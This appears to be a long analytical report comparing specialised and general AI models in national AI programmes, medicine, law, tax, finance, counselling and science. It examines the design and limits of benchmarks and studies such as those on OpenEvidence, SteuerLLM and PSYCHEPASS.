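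The essay sees a national model as the best of a bad set of options. American companies restrict their strongest models partly to stop rivals from training on the outputs, and Washington can use access as leverage, as it reportedly did when the US Treasury Secretary told Japan that selected banks would get Mythos. Foreign developers may stop releasing open-weight models, Chinese models may hide unwanted behaviour, and American companies have no interest in publishing an open model that competes with their paid ones. A national model would also give a country a better fallback when it bargains for access, and domestic companies could build specialised systems on it.

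Its historical example is the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised against building a steel mill there because South Korea had no ore and no cost advantage, but by 1981 the Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient producer. However, steelmaking changed slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, while frontier AI models improve every few months.

The August scores suggest that a national model could serve as a fallback for ordinary work. Solar Open 2 can read Korean contracts and draft Korean office documents, and it would have kept a ministry working through the nineteen days when Fable 5 was unavailable. The hardware requirements are also modest. SK Telecom reports that storing A.X K2 in a four-bit format lowers its accuracy by less than one point. At that size the model takes up about 344 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip server, while Kimi K3 needs three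 servers.

But the essay proposes the fallback for "domains where marginal differences in capability matter", such as national security and fiercely competitive industries. A model at least seven months behind is weakest there, so the argument fails in the cases the essay considers most important.

A foreign open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded is also always available. On the index in August, Kimi K2.6 was 7 points ahead of Motif 3 and 17 ahead of the best surviving Korean model. A national fallback should therefore be compared with a stored copy of the best foreign model, which a prudent country without its own model would use. For a cut-off lasting weeks or months, the stored copy is stronger and costs almost nothing.

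If foreign releases stopped for good, the stored copy would remain at 54 while Korean developers kept improving. The best Korean score rose by 15 points in the seven months to August, and at that rate Motif would pass the stored copy in little more than three months. If the right starting point is instead the surviving teams' best score of 37, only 5 points above January's best, catching up would take two years. Both estimates assume that progress continues without new foreign methods and data to borrow, which the ingredients of A.X K2 make doubtful. Still, they suggest that a national programme is valuable mainly for maintaining a team that can build the next model, and South Korea stopped funding the team that was improving fastest.

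National models can also have advantages over downloaded ones in transparency and licensing. A developer that publishes its training data, as the German and Swiss teams do, gives a ministry much better grounds for ruling out hidden behaviour than it could have with Kimi. Kan and colleagues point out that any company earning over $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate separately with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, whereas SK Telecom and LG now let anyone use and modify their models commercially. A country could get much of this security by updating a transparent, moderately sized model every year, without competing for index points.

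South Korea has decided to fund both its existing model contest and a separate frontier programme. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, now says the contest aims to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models that the world uses, a clear retreat from the earlier target of 95% of the frontier. He plans to start the frontier programme, which is meant for cyber threats and hard scientific problems, in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), roughly nine times the contest's budget. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that if the new programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the contest's winners. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University doubted that the ministry had defined its target, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

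## Medical models compared with general ones

"Medical AI" can mean a medical language model or a clinical product, and a buyer can learn little about one from a test of the other. A medical language model, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 or MedGemma, has been trained on medical text, so its specialised knowledge is in its parameters. A clinical product, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, searches a medical library for each question and uses a language model to write an answer with references. Only the clinical product can switch to a newer language model without new training.

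### Models trained on medical text

Google made Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by fine-tuning its general PaLM 2 model on medical questions and answers. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). It led for about half a year, until Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2% in November 2023 for GPT-4, a general model, without any medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes their method, Medprompt, which changes only the prompt. It picks solved questions similar to the new one as examples, has the model write out its reasoning, repeats the question with the answer options in a different order, and takes the most frequent answer.

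In 2025 Jiageng Wu and colleagues introduced BRIDGE, a set of 87 tasks in nine languages that use text from real care, from triage to billing, rather than exam questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that the team evaluated 95 models on it and that even the strongest commercial ones were unreliable. Medically tuned models often scored below newer general models. Wu and colleagues linked this to the medical models' older architectures, since general models had overtaken the bases they were built on. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of an ageing base than about the effect of medical training itself.

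*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* gives the same warning about its own results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones. It also suggests causes that a newer base model would not remove. Developers often tune on narrow text, such as research papers or clinical notes, that lacks the variety of real conversations. Further training can also damage general reasoning through forgetting. Medical training raised the scores of Fraunhofer's small German models by several points but lowered the score of the small model in Keng and Sun's jargon study.

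MedGemma, an open-weight family that Google built on its general Gemma 3 models, is the main exception. Its 27-billion-parameter version frequently came second in the HIV tests. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports only minor losses on general benchmarks compared with Gemma models of the same size. On medical images, MedGemma beat much larger general models, and its 4-billion-parameter version needed about 1/500 as much computing as the most compute-intensive competitor. A hospital that wants to read scans on its own machines may care more about this reduction in computing than about a few points on an exam.

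Very small models can also do better than larger ones on a single routine task. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters that researchers trained on one hospital's data to sort patients' requests, such as those for refills. It beat the general Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II, even though HuatuoGPT-II was trained on far more text about drugs. Neither of these larger models was trained on the hospital's data or was close to the frontier, so the test doesn't show how a frontier model would do with the hospital's rules in its prompt.

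### What the clinical products add

OpenEvidence drew its answers from 35 million peer-reviewed publications as of February 2025, according to the investment researchers Contrary Research, and attaches citations so that doctors can check them. It signed content agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2025 and with the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that June. *OpenEvidence is a technological Trojan horse at the gates of clinical practice* (Miljković, 2026), an essay critical of the company, also lists the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, as official partners.

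A general model with web search can find the abstracts of most of these articles, but publishers can keep the full text behind a subscription, so OpenEvidence has more to search. OpenEvidence is free to verified American clinicians and earns money from advertising. The publisher Wolters Kluwer includes UpToDate Expert AI in an individual subscription that costs about $699 a year. Neither company discloses how it built its system, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the performance comes from the library, the language model or any extra training.

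### The New York study

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health. They compared three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They turned on web search for the general models, so those could also look things up, but only on the open web.

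The team used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores free-text answers against criteria that physicians wrote. For the third test, they sampled 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve American physicians, three per answer, rated the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The team included Google's automatic search summaries for comparison. Dennstädt reported the scores in *Medicine*.

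| System | Exam questions, % correct | HealthBench, of 100 | Real queries, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led in every comparison, but by very different margins. On the exam questions, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions in 500, which chance could easily explain. On the real queries, a free search summary did as well as the two clinical products.

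According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first version of the study involved no physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge of the HealthBench answers, although OpenAI had written the test and one of its models scored highest. One reviewer called this circular and also objected that general models might have seen the public questions during training. The team then added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public, and replaced the single judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models under test. The reviewer accepted this only as an improvement, remarking that "we are being played by the tech companies", and asked the team to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team agreed and now describes HealthBench as supplementary.

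Another objection was that the general models were tested through a programming interface, while the researchers had to type every question into the clinical products' websites, where hidden settings may shorten or reshape answers. The researchers replied that the vendors offered no other form of access. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, because a doctor has to read whatever format the product delivers.

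The dates of the answers also affect the comparison. When the team revised the paper, it replaced the general models with versions available in February 2026. It kept the clinical products' answers to the exam and HealthBench questions from September and November 2025, so the general models had three to five extra months of development. All the systems answered in the same month only on the hospital queries.

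The physicians' ratings are noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20 for individual answers. Yet each of the twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products on average, which is hard to explain as noise.

The raters could also leave notes on poor answers, and the team sorted these notes by type of error. OpenEvidence received four notes about factual errors, close to the three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. But it received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The physicians found no significant differences in harmful or invented content, though 100 queries are too few to detect rare dangers.

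OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked to use its system for an in-house medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, notes that the team had submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, and quotes Oermann as saying that they had disclosed their interests as the rules required. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, also argued that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one whose makers had chosen not to train on them. His point about contamination is fair for the two public tests but does not apply to the hospital queries. Contrary Research also credits OpenEvidence with a perfect score on the licensing exam, a multiple-choice test of the kind Nadler now rejects.

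### The study on OpenEvidence's questions

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the New York paper came out. Less than two weeks later, that group posted the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search on for the general models.

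The main questions came from OpenEvidence's platform, where American physicians had asked them during one week of June 2026. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part, but the researchers had no affiliation with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

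Each physician saw two answers to a question from their own specialty, side by side and in identical formatting, and chose the better one on each of five measures. In all, 149 physicians from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. Feng and colleagues summarised the choices as a win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

A system that wins 45 comparisons out of 100, loses 20 and ties 35 has a win difference of 25 points. The table gives results for answers without visible citations. The last row uses HealthBench questions, and the other rows use questions from OpenEvidence users.

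| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Accuracy, HealthBench questions | 14.1 | −2.9 | −9.1 | −8.0 |

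Many of these preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called "much better", OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank from 24.7 points to 9.6. Against GPT-5.5, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and no different in 40%.

The weakest part of the design is the sample. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half already had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points and physicians without accounts by 22.6, so familiarity explains only part of the lead. The typical physician spent about two minutes reading two answers and rating them on five measures, which is enough time to judge whether an answer looks right but rarely enough to check it.

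### How both results can come from the same products

Each team took its real questions from a tool on one side of the comparison, either medical or general. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and bring it that kind of question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians typed short questions into GPT, while the questions from OpenEvidence were far longer.

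A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose physicians prefer OpenEvidence by 40 points on requests for published facts and prefer the general models by 20 points on open-ended cases. If four fifths of the questions ask for published facts, OpenEvidence's win difference is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20, or 28 points. If only one fifth do, it is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 20, or −8 points, so the ranking reverses even though the products give the same answers.

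The source of the questions cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed every general model on that benchmark by more than 14 points in the New York study but led them all in the later one. The teams drew different samples from the same benchmark, so the grading or the answers must have differed too.

In New York, language models marked the HealthBench answers against fixed lists of criteria, so an answer earned no credit for a good point missing from the list. Feng and colleagues had specialists choose freely between two answers. They also gave the same pairs to GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to judge. The three models' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the model judges mostly agreed with the physicians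 that OpenEvidence was best, so biased judges alone would not have put it near the bottom in New York, and the fixed criteria or the older answers probably contributed more to its low ranking.

The studies also used different measures. The New York physicians rated clarity, on which OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 out of 4. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which would roughly halve its gap to Claude's overall 3.52. Feng and colleagues left out clarity and asked about the quality of sources and the ease of checking, where a product that searches medical journals should do well.

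Presentation may have amplified this. Feng and colleagues collected OpenEvidence's answers through a programming interface, partly because copying from its website can spoil the formatting or cut off text, and they displayed all the answers in the same way. The New York team had only the website, so copying may have caused some of the disorganisation its physicians complained about. Length also mattered for the three general models, which did much better on accuracy when their answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence won whether its answer was longer or shorter.

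Newer model versions explain less of the difference between the two studies than one might expect. The later study used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which should have made OpenEvidence look worse by comparison. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence on the hospital queries in February and lost to it in June. OpenEvidence may have improved in between, but it does not number its versions, so outsiders can't check.

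Specialists could separate these causes inexpensively by comparing new answers to NYU's 100 queries under the later study's rules, but NYU has published only examples of the queries. Until somebody does this, the two studies support narrower conclusions than their headlines. General models seem better at the mixture of things clinicians ask a general chatbot, and OpenEvidence seems better at looking up medical evidence. Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

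### Severe errors

A third test, with questions from neither side, favours the clinical products. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) comes from ARISE, a research network led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard. It contains 1,100 tasks drawn from consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system makes a severe error when following its advice could seriously harm the patient, including when the advice leaves out something essential. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

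Palmer reports that in the July 2026 version, four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the clinical products were not significant. General models did better when several worked on a case together.

Selection may favor the clinical systems somewhat, because the researchers showed each company its own results on 100 hand-run questions before four companies opened their systems to full testing. UpToDate is not included. The results also seem inconsistent with the New York notes, in which physicians complained of missing safety information in OpenEvidence's answers more often than in any other system's. NOHARM has far more cases and a fixed definition of harm, so it deserves more weight on this point.

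The four products may use general models underneath. If so, the comparison is between a general model on its own and a general model with a medical library and careful instructions. Feng and colleagues similarly say their result means that engineering for a particular group of users improves the answers, not that general models cannot do the job. A company that builds a product this way can keep pace with the frontier by changing the underlying model, as long as the model's developer keeps selling it access.

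### What happens to patients

None of these tests measured whether patients got better. A randomised study by the ARISE team came closer by testing 101 American generalist physicians on written cases. Those with AI help did better than those with conventional resources, but scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. They also often left out good recommendations that the AI had made, which would limit how much a more accurate product could help patients.

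Popularity is no substitute for such evidence. OpenEvidence (2026) advertised that physicians in that study, who could choose any tool, used its product for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots combined for 19.8%. The product is free and built for doctors, which would explain much of that preference even if its answers were only average.

The best field evidence so far comes from a general model. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan health care provider working with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly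 between the groups.

Nadler told Palmer that he would welcome studies comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths in health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Such studies would have to follow patients for months. Jonathan Chen of Stanford, one of the ARISE researchers, pointed out that AI models change faster than randomised trials can finish. A hospital choosing between a clinical product and a general model in late 2026 therefore has to rely on tests of written answers. It can improve on the published tests by having its doctors compare the current versions on its own questions.

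## Tests in law, tax, finance, counselling and science

Tax law ought to suit a specialised model, because a correct answer cites the right paragraph of the right statute, the rules change often, and one wrong step can make the rest wrong. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small German tax model that beat all but one of the general models tested.

The team, based mainly at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, started from Mistral Small, a general open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, and inserted eight new layers, which brought it to 28 billion. They trained only the new layers and the parts that handle vocabulary, to preserve the model's general abilities. The training material was 6.3 billion tokens of German text and about 1.5 million tax questions with answers. To produce questions, the team took about 1,800 real examination questions, searched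 the web for legal sources on each, and had a language model answer from those sources and write three new questions. After repeating the cycle and removing faulty items, they had 485,092 question-answer pairs.

The test consists of 115 questions from past examinations at the same university. A language model marked the answers against solutions that assign points to each legal statement. On a sample, its marks agreed well with the average marks of human graders, who often disagreed with one another.

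| Model | Type | Parameters, billions | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 671 | 39 |
| SteuerLLM | specialised | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 27 | 23 |
| SteuerLLM without private data | specialised | 28 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | general | not disclosed | 22 |
| Mistral Small (the base) | general | 24 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 72 | 19 |

Thirteen of the fourteen general models scored below 25%. But the only closed model of the fourteen was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so the test included no frontier model from the time of publication. DeepSeek-R1, which beat SteuerLLM by 11 points, was already a year old. Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject, so SteuerLLM's 28% is too low to trust it with a tax return. All the models answered without looking up the statutes, whereas a real product would look them up.

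The team made a version without the private data because it could not legally publish part of the training material. That version scored 241 points, against 212 for the unadapted base and 294 for the full model. By these figures, 53 of the 82 points that specialisation added came from the private data, although Wind and colleagues credit the public method with most of the gain. The test had only 115 questions, so the difference between the two versions could be chance. If it is real, the private data put SteuerLLM ahead of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3, which the public version only matched.

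### Legal models and their bases

Chinese developers have built many legal models, some on old base models and some on recent ones. On the Chinese legal test ChJGBench, two legal models with older bases, Wisdom-Interrogatory and DISC-LawLLM-7B, averaged 0.37 and 0.45, while the best general model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.75. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which reports this comparison, suggests that legal training cannot make up for a base model that reasons poorly and follows instructions badly. The paper's own newly trained legal model scored 0.689 on the legal knowledge part of the test, ahead of Gemini's 0.644.

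In *LexRubric* (2026), a set of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, frontier general models also beat most legal ones. The best legal model, LegalOne-8B, scored 65.14%, ahead of several general models, with only 8 billion parameters. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that the model, which was built from Qwen3, beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max on several measures. The paper left other legal models out of the comparison because they were too far behind the general ones.

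A model for a single branch of law won by a wider margin. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports an average score of 0.68 for LaborLawLLM over twelve labour-law tasks, against 0.61 for the strongest general models and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. The general models included GPT-4o and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, both well behind the frontier when the results came out in January 2026.

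Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, tested its own model against much stronger rivals. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that they consider roughly level with the frontier of November 2025. The company continued the model's pretraining on selected text, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate citations. At most three dozen people did this in three months on up to 368 B200 chips. The final run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole programme. Most of the $40 million went on research and engineering that can be reused.

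The table shows percentage scores from the company's own tests, in which every model had the same tools. Thomson is the specialised model, and the other four are general.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 76.1 |
| Harvey's legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
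| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

In law, specialised training added 5.1 points to a base model that had trailed Opus 4.8 by 5.0, which closed the gap but gave Thomson no meaningful lead. In tax, which the company also targeted, Thomson still trailed two general models. Its coding got worse, a mild case of forgetting.

Thomson did better when the company gave it access to licensed legal databases and Reuters news and had lawyers judge it against OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. Thirty-five attorney editors wrote 3,035 requests, two thirds of them legal, and compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote each one. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%. They rated Thomson's legal answers 5 to 10 points higher than its rivals' for completeness, but between 1.2 points lower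 and 2.4 points higher for legal soundness.

The databases explain much of this preference. When the company removed Thomson's legal tools and left only news search, the lawyers preferred the full system on 57% of legal requests and the stripped one on 24%, about the same margin as the full system had over the general models. Chen and colleagues did not give GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8 the same databases. Without that comparison, the result is better evidence for the value of legal databases than for the value of training a legal model.

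### Legal and financial products

Buyers of legal AI mostly choose between finished products, and independent tests have found little difference between these and general chatbots. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each reply without knowing which product had written it. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that ChatGPT's answers were 80% accurate, the same as the average for the legal products.

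The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. This measure made up 40% of the total score, so the lead added 2.4 points. All four products finished between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. ChatGPT did better than the legal products on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web while they often searched only their own databases.

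Vendors could withdraw before publication, which may have removed weak performers. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes that the market leaders were missing, so the result is weak evidence about Westlaw or LexisNexis.

A September 2025 test of contract drafting had a similar result. The research group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 real drafting tasks to seven legal tools and six general ones, and reviewers combined automatic scoring with expert judgement. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that 58.3% of the general tools' drafts and 57.6% of the legal tools' were reliable, a difference well within chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored highest at 73.3%. The best human lawyer scored 70%, one task fewer.

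The legal tools did warn users about risky clauses more often, in 83% of cases compared with 55% for the general tools and none for the human lawyers, according to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Two thirds of the legal tools also worked inside Microsoft Word, where lawyers write contracts. The researchers considered this kind of convenience, rather than the quality of the drafts, the main reason to buy a specialised tool.

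Vendors' own tests show much larger differences. Ivo, which sells contract review software, tested its product on 19 real contracts against an experienced lawyer and Anthropic's Claude for Word, then running Opus 4.6. Lawyers who did not know the source of each review gave Ivo 4.52 out of 10, Claude 3.50 and the human 4.56. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) notes that none of these scores looks impressive. Ivo calls the benchmark independent, but its chief executive said the company had designed it. Ivo's product had the client's negotiating rules built into its configuration, while Claude received them in a prompt.

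GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* ranks the company's legal assistant ahead of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every task category. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026), which used another language model as judge, reports failures by three general models that its own product avoided. These vendors may be right about the tasks their customers care about, but each chose the contracts, questions and scoring, so their results carry less weight than the two independent tests.

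Invented citations are the best-known danger of using AI in law, and specialised products have produced fewer of them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites older studies in which legal research products made false or unsupported statements on 17% to 33% of queries, and general models on at least 58%. These figures come from different sets of questions, and the general models could not search. In the study of the legal products, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, GPT-4 made such statements on 43% of the same questions, which suggests that the products' advantage is real but smaller than the older figures imply.

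Newer general models have not clearly solved the problem of invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* also reports that the rate did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) traces most of the fabrications that reached courts to consumer chatbots, but many more people use those than use Westlaw, so the count does not measure the error rate per question.

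Independent tests comparing financial products with chatbots are rarer. Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, published in 2025, contains 537 research questions of the kind analysts answer from company filings. It covered only general models, and the best, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly. The evidence on specialised finance models therefore comes from BloombergGPT, which performed worse than GPT-4, and Bridgewater's tuned model, which beat GPT-5.5 on the firm's own judgements.

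### Counselling

*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, January 2026) compared six general models with six that their developers had specialised for psychological counselling. Another language model played 100 clients, based on anonymised cases from a Chinese counselling platform. Each client followed a script through five stages of a session, with 40 to 50 turns, and tested particular skills. To test memory, for example, the client would refer back to a quarrel it had mentioned earlier.

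DeepSeek-R1 then judged pairs of conversations on twelve skills, and the team paired models with similar records over four rounds, as in a chess tournament. They turned the results into ratings with the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where r is a model's rating. All six general models ranked above all six counselling models.

| Model | Type | Rating | Contests won, % |
|---|---|---|---|
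| GPT-5.2 | general | 143 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 138 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (lowest general) | general | 104 | 50.4 |
| PsyLLM (highest counselling) | specialised | 90 | 46.2 |
| EmoLLM V3.0 (lowest) | specialised | 44 | 4.8 |

The ratings understate the differences between models. Under the rating formula, GPT-5.2's 99-point lead would mean that it beats EmoLLM in only 64% of contests, although EmoLLM lost nearly every contest it entered, mostly against other weak models. The order of the models is more reliable than the gaps between their ratings. Two professional counsellors checked 30 cases and agreed almost perfectly with the judge when a strong model met a weak one, but only moderately when both models were strong, so the ranking at the top is less certain.

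PsyLLM scored 139 on empathy, above GPT-5.2's 131, but only 73 on moving a session forward, where GPT-5.2 scored 191. The specialised models had learned to sound supportive but not to run a session. Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the tournament's results. The trained model won 59.5% of comparisons with its original version and lost 26%, with the rest tied, but it became worse at handling crises, giving suggestions and respecting professional ethics. A developer that rewards warmth alone could therefore produce a counselling model that people like but that handles emergencies badly.

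The clients were simulated, so the study does not show which models help people. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth, adults with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot specialised for therapy, reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not a general chatbot, so it does not show which kind of chatbot helps patients more.

### Reading laboratory evidence

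A specialist science model has to interpret evidence as well as know facts. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,116 questions on experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of which require reading a spectrum, a microscope image or a gel. The first version appeared in August 2026, and newer models have been added since. The 24 general models average 37.3% and the four science-specialised ones 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 54.9%, compared with 29.0% for the best specialist, Intern-S2 Preview-397B.

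All four specialists belong to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family, because few other scientific language models can read images. The comparison therefore tests one laboratory's approach more than scientific training in general, and Han and colleagues warn that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size and training. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes general models, but its competitors Google and OpenAI took the top places. Claude's safety filters blocked some questions about viruses, and the team marked those as wrong, which lowered Anthropic's results.

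Misreading images was the most common cause of errors in the typical model, accounting for a third of them. The next most common was relying on familiar knowledge over the figure provided. More scientific text would not fix either problem. Letting models run code on the images and search the web raised Gemini 4 Argon's score only to 56.1%, though the cheaper Qwen3.8 Flash gained almost nine points.

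### Models trained on measurements

Other scientific models train directly on measurements rather than on images or sentences. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, as numbers at points on a global grid, and calculates the state six hours from now. Running it forty times, each time on the latest results, gives a ten-day forecast. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, trains like a language model but predicts the next letter of DNA. AlphaFold 2 calculates a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks.

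General chatbots do not compete directly with these specialised models, because they were never built to output a grid of air pressures or the coordinates of thousands of atoms. The specialised models' predictions can also be checked against real outcomes. GraphCast's forecasts can be compared with the weather that followed, and they beat the main European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Such models are usually overtaken by better specialised models, as when Google DeepMind improved on its own GraphCast with GenCast a year later.

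Most of them are also cheap to train. The training costs in the table assume the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour. Where developers disclosed only the number of operations, or the figures needed to calculate it, chip time is estimated with the earlier formula.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Cost of one final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | about 170,000 protein structures | 93 million | about $34,000 |
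| GraphCast (2023) | 39 years of weather records | 37 million | about $43,000 |
| ESM3 (2024), proteins | 2.8 billion proteins | 98 billion | about $1.5 million |
| Evo 2 (2025), genomes | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 40 billion | about $3.1 million |

Data is the expensive part of a scientific model such as AlphaFold 2. The American operator of the public protein archive has estimated that determining a structure costs around $100,000 on average, so the 170,000 structures behind AlphaFold 2 would cost about $17 billion to replace. Governments paid for most of that work over fifty years and published the results. A country with good measurements of its own, such as a dense network of weather stations or a large collection of genomes, can therefore build a world-class model in that field for less than a competitive chatbot would cost.

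General models increasingly use these specialist models as tools. In the Virtual Lab, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2024, several copies of GPT-4o acted as a research team and designed small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. They chose a protein language model, AlphaFold and a physics program to do the biological calculations that GPT-4o could not, and wrote the code connecting them. Laboratory tests of 92 designs found two that bound better to recent variants.

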